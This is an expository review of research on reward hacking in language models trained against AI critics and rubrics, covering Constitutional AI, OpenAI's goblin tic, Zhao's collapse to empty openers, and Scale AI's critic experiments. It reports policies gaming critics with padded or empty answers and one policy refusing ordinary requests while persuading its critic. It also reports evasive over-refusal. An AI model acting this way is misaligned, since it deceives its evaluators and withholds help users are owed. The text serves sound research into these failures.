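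A rubric can reward hedging directly. Suppose a rubric for medical questions gives two points for a safety disclaimer and takes none off for a needless one. A stock disclaimer then earns two points on every question. Bai and colleagues mention that their method could be used to train a model on purpose to add heavy caveats to certain kinds of advice. If a sentence or two of instructions can do this, loosely worded instructions can presumably have the same effect by accident.

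Other critics penalize uncertainty. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the critic received a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer. It had to output YES if the policy's final answer matched the reference, and NO if it didn't match or if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. The policy received a reward of 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO.

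Under this scheme a policy should never admit ignorance. If its best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. A penalty for wrong answers would change the calculation. If a wrong answer cost c and an admission of ignorance still earned 0, a guess would earn

$$p-(1-p)\,c$$

which is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1 it pays to guess only when the guess is more likely right than wrong, and with c = 3 only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Zhao's team set c at 0, as many developers do, and a policy that trains long enough on such a reward should lose the habit of expressing doubt.

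The same can happen without a reference answer. Moonshot AI acknowledges in its technical report on the model Kimi K2 (2025) that the rubrics the model used to grade its own answers may favour confident answers. The critic in *How2Everything* treats severe vagueness as a failure. This rule is sensible for a recipe, but it would push a policy towards false precision on a question whose honest answer is "it depends".

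The best record of evasiveness growing during training comes from a policy trained on human feedback. Before developing Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues trained an assistant on comparisons in which crowdworkers tried to pick the more harmless of two answers. Refusing to answer is harmless, so the crowdworkers preferred refusals. The assistant often answered controversial questions with a canned "I can't answer that", and after one objectionable question it could keep evading for the rest of the conversation.

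The Constitutional AI paper reports on a similar policy trained on comparisons from that earlier period, but its final tests used different instructions. When two answers were equally harmless, crowdworkers were now told to prefer the one that engaged with the question and explained any objection. Under these instructions, the policy's harmlessness rating fell over the later stages of training. The researchers suspect that the policy was becoming more evasive, which the older comparisons rewarded and the new testers marked down. They didn't count evasive answers, so this is an inference from the ratings. It does fit the pattern of overoptimization well, if ratings under the new instructions are treated as the measure of true quality.

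The policies trained on AI labels were almost never evasive. Asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the policy trained on human comparisons declined to respond, while one trained with a constitution described racial bias in the criminal justice system. This may be partly because the rewritten answers from the preparatory stage were rarely evasive. Over-training changed the outputs of these policies in a different way.

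### Stock phrases

When Bai and colleagues trained their constitutional models for too long, the models became overly harsh with people who sent provocative prompts. They also began adding boilerplate, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers to these prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model answered no and explained why racism is harmful. It then told the user that it was normal to wonder about such things, that they were worthy exactly as they were, and that the model was there to listen. The answer is correct, but the reassurance would suit someone in distress, and nothing in the question suggests that the user was distressed.

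The researchers don't trace these phrases to a cause, but their principles may explain them. In the preparatory stage, one of the 16 instructions for rewriting an answer tells the model to write more like a caring friend or therapist, so the policy sometimes writes that way before reinforcement learning begins. The principles for comparing answers then favour the answer that is friendlier, more polite, more thoughtful or less likely to offend. An answer that includes reassurance will often look slightly better on those terms than one that doesn't. Since a general reassurance can follow almost any answer, adding one can slightly raise the policy's reward on nearly every prompt.

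Harshness can arise in a similar way. If the critic has to choose the less harmful of two replies to a hateful question, the reply that condemns the question more strongly may look safer, and after many updates the policy can end up condemning every question, including harmless ones.

A milder version of this drift appears without reinforcement learning, when a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites one answer. In an example from the paper, a user asks for advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model's first rewrite advises against theft and suggests food banks. In its next critique, the model finds nothing wrong with this answer, but it is still asked to look for faults. In the third critique it calls for stronger condemnation, and in the fourth it objects that the strong wording may be too much for young children. The final version no longer mentions that theft is illegal and ends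 with a general reminder to treat others ethically and respectfully.

Across many prompts, each further round of rewriting raised the harmlessness score and lowered the helpfulness score from reward models trained on human comparisons. Bai's team warns that such scores become less reliable as they get higher, so the later gains in harmlessness may be partly illusory.

One of several remedies the researchers describe for over-training was to rewrite the principles the critic uses to compare answers. Three of the 16 now tell the critic to avoid answers that are, for example, preachy, accusatory or condescending. This gives it a reason to mark down a lecture it would otherwise have rated harmless.

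Another was choosing one of the 16 principles at random for each comparison, which made the reward model approximate an average over them. With this average, a phrase gains little if the critic overrates it under only one principle, but as much as before if the critic overrates it under most or all of them. The researchers found that the reward model behaved more robustly with 16 principles than with one. In the preparatory stage, using more principles made no difference to the harmlessness scores of the rewritten answers, though the researchers believe it made those answers more varied.

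The remaining remedies concern the strength of the labels. If a critic picks option (A) with a probability of 0.55, a "soft" label keeps the 0.55, while a "hard" label rounds it up to 1. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. The researchers suspect that this is because the critic's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that choices given a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. Hard labels train the reward model to treat every close call as a clear win.

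This didn't work for a second version of the method, in which the critic writes out its reasoning before it chooses. By the end of its reasoning the critic has usually settled on one option, which then gets a probability close to 1. Policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. To counter this, the researchers clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. Clamping to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and clamping to between 40% and 60% helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results.

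We can calculate the strength of this measure with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which a label of p separates the scores of two answers by log(p/(1 − p)). If the policy also trains by the tilting rule with b = 1, it multiplies the odds of the preferred answer against the other by e to the power of that gap, which is p/(1 − p).

| Label | Gap in score | Factor by which the odds grow |
|---|---|---|
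| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.5 |

Clamping weakens the critic's labels but doesn't correct its choices. If the critic favours the answer with the reassuring phrase, the policy still moves towards that answer after clamping, but far less for the same KL penalty. In this respect, clamping resembles a tighter penalty or an earlier stop. It probably also gave the human labels for helpfulness more influence on the reward model, because it weakened the labels for harmlessness.

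The researchers judged these remedies qualitatively. They report that the remedies seemed to make responses more varied and better, but they give no figures for how often the boilerplate appeared before and after each change. Their account shows that over-training on AI labels produced stock phrases in 2022, but it is much weaker evidence about which remedy helped most.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why the company's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, some users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. It found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but a few months later, with GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a much larger increase.

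OpenAI found that the creatures were concentrated in responses from Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality that instructed the model to be playful with language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The instruction explains part of this, since playful writing might well mention goblins. To find out whether training had amplified the habit, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

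OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without it. The model uses the same parameters in every setting, so an update that makes a phrase more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse some of a model's outputs as training examples. If those outputs mention goblins, the model learns the habit directly in the next round of training. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

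In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention them.

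OpenAI doesn't state whether a language model produced the Nerdy reward. It could have come from a critic following written instructions, a reward model fitted to human choices, or something else. The case is therefore good evidence that a reward can spread a verbal tic and that the tic can outlast the setting in which it began, but not that AI critics are especially likely to cause this.

Both cases also show a limit of scoring each answer separately. Training raises the average score of single answers, so nothing in the objective depends on how much one answer resembles the next. A goblin in one answer may be charming, and a kind word to an upset user may be exactly right, so a critic that gives each a little extra credit isn't obviously misjudging any single answer. The fault is the repetition, which a daily user will notice but the score doesn't measure. OpenAI remarks that this habit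 crept in without the failed evaluation or sudden jump in a training measurement that usually points to a bug. Apart from the KL penalty, the basic set-up has little to discourage a policy from giving every user the same flourish.

### Empty answers

Training can also remove the answer altogether. Zhao and colleagues found this when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 30,000 questions, and the critic, a Qwen model with 72 billion, compared its answers with reference answers as described above. During the run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. When the researchers then tested the policy on 5,000 new questions, its entire answer was "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases. Almost all the rest were similar openers, such as a promise to solve the problem step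 by step, with no solution after it. The critic accepted about 90% of these answers as correct.

With a reward of 1 for a YES, an opener earned about 0.9 on average. A real attempt at the question would earn as much only if the critic accepted it nine times out of ten, which a small model would struggle to achieve on hard questions. The openers were also easy to find, since language models often begin solutions with such phrases and the policy only had to stop there. A KL penalty with an initial weight of 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse.

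The critic marked ordinary answers well. On 500 questions that five of the researchers marked by hand, its verdicts agreed with theirs with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then tested how often it and other models accepted ten empty answers, including a blank space, a full stop, a colon and the word "Solution", on five sets of questions. On average, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrongly answered YES 66.8% of the time, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 80.6%, GPT-4o 14.6% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 12.4%. For the worst combination of empty answer and question set, the rate was 53.6% for GPT-4o and 57.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. Developers have since replaced all these models, and newer ones may do better.

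The critics made these errors even though their instructions said to output NO for an incomplete solution. The researchers hypothesize that large models tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, overlooking the policy's answer. To test this, they removed the question from the critic's input, leaving only the answer and the reference. The large Qwen model's error rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on school arithmetic problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions, so the hypothesis can't be the whole explanation. Some open-ended answers also can't be marked without knowing the question.

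Asking the critic to reason before deciding, and taking the majority of five verdicts, lowered the large Qwen model's average error from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The researchers tried to fix this by training new critics on empty answers. They began with an existing set of 160,000 answers, each labelled YES or NO by the large Qwen model. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which usually just restates the task. They labelled all of these NO and trained two critics, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the combined 180,000 examples. On the ten empty answers, none of which had appeared in the training data, the smaller critic was wrong 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst, compared with 0.8% and 5.4% for the larger one. The smaller critic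 still agreed with human markers about as well as GPT-4o did.

The 20,000 extra examples account for only part of this improvement. An earlier critic of the same size, trained on just the original 160,000 examples, had an average error of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the same Qwen model without such training. The extra examples mainly reduced the worst-case error, from 11.5% to 2.9%. This reduction matters more than the average suggests, because a policy in training can exploit a single answer that the critic reliably overrates.

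For the same reason, the ten fixed phrases are an easier test for the critic than training. A policy can try millions of answers and adjust to whatever the repaired critic still accepts. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a new policy against the repaired critic, so they haven't ruled out that the collapse could recur in another form. They note that their examples cover only the openings of solutions, and that phrases typical of endings, such as a claim to have checked the result, might also fool a critic.

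## Does a more accurate critic prevent the problem?

Replacing a critic that accepts padded or empty answers with a more accurate one has so far delayed and reduced overoptimization but not eliminated it. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed their experiment to measure the harm from critics that misapply a sound rubric separately from the harm from flawed rubrics.

### A weak critic and a strong one

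The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters four times, twice on about 12,500 medical prompts and twice on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each domain, one run used a weak critic and the other a strong one, with all other settings the same.

To choose the critics, they had several models mark the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts in each domain. They compared the marks with the majority verdict of their panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel evaluated the policies but never supplied a reward.

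| Critic | Domain | Agreement with panel | Wrongly credited | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (weak) | medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o mini (weak) | science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all verdicts. When a critic wrongly refuses credit, the policy misses a chance to learn something useful, but when it wrongly gives credit, it trains the policy to repeat whatever earned the credit. The strong critic, an open model from OpenAI, costs much more to run, which is partly why developers often settle for weaker ones.

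Since the panel also consists of language models, the researchers compared its judgements with those of medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each domain. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria and reaches 100 for perfect agreement. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong critic just over 80, and the weak critic 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong critic therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel models did, and the weak critic was only about five points behind. The comparison used other rubrics and answers from older models, so it supports the panel's general competence more than its verdicts in the experiment.

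### Counting false credits

A rising reward can come from better answers, from exploited mistakes, or from both. To tell them apart, the researchers looked only at credits that the policy had just gained. Every 25 training steps the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. For each criterion, let N be 1 if the critic gives credit now but gave none at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. Let J be 1 if all three panel models reject the criterion, and let w be its weight. Then

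$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

where the sums run over every criterion of every test prompt.

This example uses only the three positive criteria from the bread question's rubric: staleness (5 points), the cause (3) and the freezer (2). At one checkpoint, the critic credits only the statement about staleness. At the next, the policy writes, "Bread goes stale faster in the fridge because of the temperature. Freeze it if you want to keep it for longer", and the critic credits all three criteria. The newly credited criteria are worth 3 + 2 = 5 points. Staleness doesn't count because the policy had already earned that credit. The panel accepts the suggestion about the freezer, but all three models reject the explanation because it names no mechanism, so the exploitation rate is 3/5, or 60%. If even one panel model had accepted the explanation, the rate would have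 been 0, so the measure tends to underestimate exploitation.

The rates differed greatly between the critics.

| Domain | Weak critic | Strong critic |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak critic, the policy's reward rose sharply in both domains while the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts levelled off. In medicine, the panel reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Under the strong critic, the two rewards stayed close together.

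One critic agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts, but about a fifth of the new credits it gave were false. Agreement can be this high because it counts every verdict, including easy ones on points that an answer plainly omits. Most criteria are this easy at the start, when the policy earns only about a quarter of the available points. Training depends on the credits, and false credits make up a larger share of those than of all verdicts.

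The rate is an imperfect measure of what the policy learned. A credit that the critic gives at one checkpoint, withdraws at the next and then gives again counts as new both times, so some false credits may reflect inconsistent marking. The rising trend under the weak critic is harder to explain this way, because that critic stayed the same throughout.

A more capable policy didn't help. When the researchers repeated the medical run under the weak critic with Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger models scored higher with the panel, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. These runs are the nearest thing to a replication, because compute costs kept the researchers from repeating any run with a different random seed. The gap between weak and strong critics is large and appears in both domains, but small differences between runs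 could be due to chance.

As an outside check, the researchers tested the medical policies on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded the responses.

| Training step | Weak critic | Strong critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

On HealthBench, the policy trained under the weak critic peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. Under the strong critic, the score peaked later and higher, and then barely moved. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with reward models, though the fall here is gentle. The drop is good evidence that the panel had detected a real loss, because neither the panel nor the training critics contributed to the HealthBench scores. But HealthBench also grades by rubric, so it can't reveal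 faults that rubrics tend to miss.

### What the critics got wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits, with about seven times as many under the weak critic as under the strong one. For each false credit, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the criterion, the critic's reason for accepting it and the panel's reasons for rejecting it, and asked it to say in one sentence what the critic had failed to check. They sorted these sentences into three groups of similar size.

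One criterion from the medical rubrics can illustrate all three. It requires the answer to state that during pregnancy, plasma volume increases more than red cell mass, which dilutes the blood. The answers below are invented.

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The answer states that plasma increases more than red cells but doesn't mention dilution. The critic treats half of the requirement as the whole.
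- **Reading in what isn't there (34.6%).** The answer mentions that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy. The critic infers that the writer had dilution in mind and gives credit for a claim the answer never makes.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer states that the heart works harder during pregnancy. It is on the right subject, but it is a different claim.

All three mistakes favour answers that mention many points over answers that establish a few. A policy trained against the critic can therefore exploit them by mentioning everything that might be on the list, without needing to find a strange loophole.

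The proportions of the different kinds of mistakes hardly changed over training, between domains or between critics. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the mistakes come from basic difficulties in checking a rubric rather than from one model's blind spots. This is plausible, but a single model wrote all the diagnoses, so part of the uniformity could come from how that model describes mistakes. If the researchers are right, a stronger critic will make fewer mistakes of the same kinds, and a policy won't need a new strategy to exploit them.

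### A flawed rubric under a good critic

To look for faults in the rubrics, the researchers compared the policy's answers before and after training on the medical run with the strong critic. The panel models judged 500 pairs of answers and preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they did not. Excluding ties, they switched from the trained policy to the untrained one on 304 of 432 prompts when judging without the rubric.

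Without the rubric, each judge rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
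| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Critic error can't account for most of this, because the preference for the trained policy held up when the panel itself applied the rubric. The likelier cause is what the rubrics rewarded. Across the 12,956 criteria the researchers classified, 90.2% of the total weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a formatting style. Only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented detail. The imbalance is understandable because rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should contain but can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

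The policy's changes during training matched the weights on the criteria. The policy met 42.5% of the criteria on what to include, up from 27.6%, while the share it met on what to avoid fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the judges without a rubric rated the answers as slightly less safe than before.

The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and contained more factual claims and more false ones. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, so that differences in prompt difficulty wouldn't distort the result. Answers that met more of the including criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the proportion of their claims that were false was no higher (−0.01). So the number of false claims probably rose because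 the policy made more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be false.

The evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They didn't test the explanation directly by rebalancing the rubrics and training again. The judges' instructions may also have made the reversal larger. The researchers told the judges to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one, and the scale for factual correctness depends on the number of errors rather than their proportion. These rules are reasonable for medical advice, but they weigh against long answers. Milder instructions seem unlikely to have removed the reversal, though, given how far conciseness and relevance fell and that all three judges agreed on the direction.

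The strong critic still did better than the weak one by this test. The overall rating that judges gave without a rubric fell by about 2.3 points after medical training with the weak critic and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points. Even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong critic, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version.

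On HealthBench prompts, the same comparison showed a smaller decline of 0.24 points overall. HealthBench rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to things an answer should avoid, and this better balance might explain the smaller decline. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, and its answers to those prompts lengthened much less, which could explain the smaller decline equally well.

A more accurate critic can't fix a rubric that leaves out the penalties. Developers would have to fix the rubric itself or make it harder to exploit, for instance by randomly hiding some criteria during training.

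### A signal for when to stop

The panel requires three expensive models to mark every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't. If training has taught the policy what the rubric requires, the two should become more alike.

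At each checkpoint the researchers put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric and without it. Let $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ be the logarithms of these probabilities, averaged over the tokens in the answer. The gap is the average of

$$\Delta=\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with}}$$

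If an answer's log-probability averages −0.6 per token with the rubric and −0.9 without it, then Δ is −0.3. If the average without the rubric later rises to −0.7 and the average with it stays the same, Δ is −0.1. The average Δ is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view, and −Δ estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's distributions with and without the rubric.

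The gap was closely correlated with the panel reward, at 0.91 to 0.97 in the four runs. Under the weak critics, the gap stopped closing midway through training, at about the time the panel reward peaked, and then levelled off or widened. The critic's own reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so it did not indicate when the panel reward had peaked. For the three sizes of policy trained against the weak medical critic, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the critic's reward was highest.

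The measure would be meaningless if the gap closed because the policy had become worse at using a rubric, so the researchers had the panel mark answers that the policy wrote with the rubric in view. In medicine these answers scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the rubric, about twice the highest score the policy reached without it at any point in training. So the policy could already write answers that satisfied the panel, and training taught it only part of what it needed to do so without the rubric.

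Longer answers can't explain the signal either. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long under the weak critic and 2.8 times under the strong one, but the gap closed more steadily under the strong one.

A developer could use the gap to notice when a weak critic's feedback is no longer useful for training the policy. The gap does not protect against a bad rubric, because it measures how well the policy has learned to satisfy that rubric. In both runs with a strong critic, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained policy.

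### Rubrics that reward a false answer

A rubric can have worse flaws than a missing penalty. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks that ask for a firm conclusion the supplied documents don't support. An honest answer explains why no such conclusion is possible. Each task has a certificate listing what an honest answer must contain and must not claim.

One task required a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents reported no trials of preventing infection and only very weak evidence for hospital patients. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that awarded 20 points for the answer 0.0%, treating the lack of trials as evidence that the drug has no effect. An answer that claimed 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and an honest one scored 36. The critic applied the rubric as written, so the mistake was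 in the rubric.

To measure how often this happens, Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics, giving them no hint that the tasks were impossible. An attacking model, Claude Opus 5, read each rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5, the critic, scored this answer and a prepared honest one. Opus 5 then checked the attacking answer against the certificate. A rubric counted as exploited if the attacking answer violated the certificate but scored at least as high as the honest one.

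On 150 tasks, the share of rubrics the attacker exploited ranged from 8% for those written by Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4 mini. On 45 tasks selected for difficulty, it ranged from 36% to 98%. When the researchers turned the certificates of these 45 tasks into rubrics, the attacker exploited none of them. Sound rubrics are therefore possible for these tasks, but the experiment's design partly guaranteed this result, because the same certificate supplied both the rubric and the final check.

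The researchers also tested whether a different critic would help by replacing Haiku with the larger models Sonnet and Opus in 60 cases, keeping the rubrics and answers the same. Changing the critic changed which answer scored higher in four cases, but never whether the rubric counted as exploited. This is consistent with a fault in the rubric that no critic can correct. The evidence is weak, though, because only 10 of the 60 attacking answers violated the certificate, so a different critic could have reversed few verdicts.

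The measured rates depend much more on which model does the final check. When the researchers kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the model that compared the answers with the certificates, the exploitation rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two models flagged every answer that Opus flagged, but nobody established which model was right about the rest. The same doubt applies to any study that uses language models as its reference, including the Scale AI experiment, where another panel might have produced different rates. Comparisons between critics measured by the same panel are more reliable than the rates themselves.

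An attacker that can read the rubric is also a harsher test than training, where the policy receives only its reward. A smaller experiment replaced the attacker with best-of-n. A model that had no access to the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks, and the critic picked the highest-scoring one. The critic picked an honest answer in all 13 tasks that had one. The other five tasks had no honest answer, so 28% of the selected answers violated the certificate, compared with 44% for a random choice. A flawed rubric can thus improve answers under light optimization pressure, as in the three-answer example, where quality rose before it fell. Five samples are too few to show where the improvement would end.

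### Gains from a weak critic

If the critic's accuracy were all that mattered, training against a poor critic should help little. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the critic. Mahmoud and colleagues had considered a Qwen3 model of the same size for their own experiment, and found that it agreed with the panel on only 62% of medical and 68% of science verdicts, mostly because it gave credit too freely.

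The plans nevertheless improved. In a 225-hour study, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the starting model's for 70% of research goals. A jury of leading models used rubrics to grade plans for machine learning, medical and other research goals, and found relative gains of 12% to 22%. The human result matters more here, because a jury using rubrics can miss flaws that the rubrics don't cover.

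Several parts of the set-up may have protected the policy. A model with access to a published paper wrote the rubric for each goal, so the critic had information that the policy lacked and had less to work out. For every criterion, the critic also had to list which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan broke, for example by overlooking flaws or failing to justify a choice. A criterion earned credit only if the list was empty. Every criterion therefore included a penalty for bad content, and the medical rubrics mostly lacked such penalties.

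Goel and colleagues also penalized final plans that went over a strict length limit, though they let the model reason at any length. In early experiments, training had made the plans much longer. They attribute this to the rubrics, since a longer plan is more likely to cover more criteria, and to critics' general tendency to score longer answers higher.

The experts compared only the starting and finished models, so their preferences can't show whether quality peaked earlier in training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite the work for the further concern that gains under self-grading may not carry over to stronger evaluators. Even so, a critic that makes many mistakes can evidently improve a policy when the rubric is informative, bad content loses points and answer length is limited.

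### Critics that reason before they score

Developers can also improve a critic by having it reason in writing before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference critic was GPT-OSS-120B, the strong critic in the Scale AI experiment, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 critics on its scores, some that reasoned first and some that scored immediately, and then trained policies against these critics for up to 1,200 steps.

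With critics that scored immediately, nearly all the policies ended up with the maximum score from their own critic, while the reference score rose and then fell. This happened with critics of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With larger critics, the reference score peaked higher and fell later, much as Gao and colleagues found with larger reward models. Giving the largest critic a rubric for each prompt made it agree better with the reference but didn't prevent the fall.

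Most of the critics that reasoned first seemed to solve the problem. The table compares some of the critics on agreement, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Critic | Agreement with reference | Did the reference score keep rising? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, immediate score | 87.8 | no |
| 14 billion, immediate score, with rubrics | 89.7 | no |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the reference | 85.9 | yes |
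| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the reference | 89.3 | yes |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | no |

Agreement predicted the result poorly. The policy trained against the critic with the highest agreement in the table drifted, while the reference score rose with the critic that had the lowest.

But the rising scores were misleading. When the researchers read the answers of one 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, they found it declining ordinary requests and adding text to persuade the critic that this was the right response. The pattern was consistent across more than 100 examples. The reference model gave these answers high scores, even after the researchers repeatedly rewrote its instructions to guard against the trick. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the policy won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

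Reasoning critics therefore didn't prevent reward hacking in this experiment, but they may have been harder to exploit. The reference's scores for the policies rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, which the researchers take as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy. Critics trained to reason at greater length also produced policies with higher reference scores, and reward hacking was worst with the critics that reasoned least. Since answers that deceive the reference also get high scores from it, the experiment can't show how much of this advantage was real.

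The result also casts some doubt on whether exploitation rates under the strong critic in the Scale AI experiment would have stayed steady in longer runs. Those runs lasted fewer than 500 steps, and their critic was the same model that Liu's policies deceived after much longer training. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues trained policies against small critics and used no KL penalty. But even if the exploitation rate shows no upward trend over a few hundred steps, the critic may still have a weakness that longer training would expose.

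Measuring accuracy more carefully wouldn't remove this uncertainty. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy on mathematics against two related critics, which were 97.9% and 93.3% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the more accurate critic in all three runs, but the less accurate one in only one of three. The experiment was small, and the researchers had planted the exploits in the policy's earlier training to make them common enough to study. Still, the result fits the collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw, where a critic that graded ordinary answers well also accepted empty ones.

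## Which of a critic's flaws does training find, and how soon?

An ordinary critic has many flaws, not all of them known, so when a policy picks up a bad habit, researchers can rarely tell which flaw rewarded it or when training began to exploit that flaw. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known flaw to an otherwise ordinary critic.

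### A critic with a known flaw

Their set-up, called CHERRL, uses two copies of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. One copy marks each answer against the rubric and returns a clean score between 0 and 1. The other ignores the rubric and looks for a single feature, such as a particular phrase. The reward is

$$\text{reward}=\text{clean score}+0.5\times\text{bonus}$$

where the bonus is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. An answer with the feature and a clean score of 0.4 therefore beats an answer without it and a clean score of 0.8. In terms of the earlier split of a score into quality, bias and noise, the bonus is a bias of known size and the clean score stands in for quality. The clean critic has flaws too, of course. When two of the researchers marked a sample of answers by hand, their scores differed from the clean critic's by 0.095 on average.

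The policy was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instructions with constraints that an answer must satisfy, and tried four features on each:

- specific words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free to ask" on HealthBench
- a warm tone, such as a blessing or a reassuring goodbye
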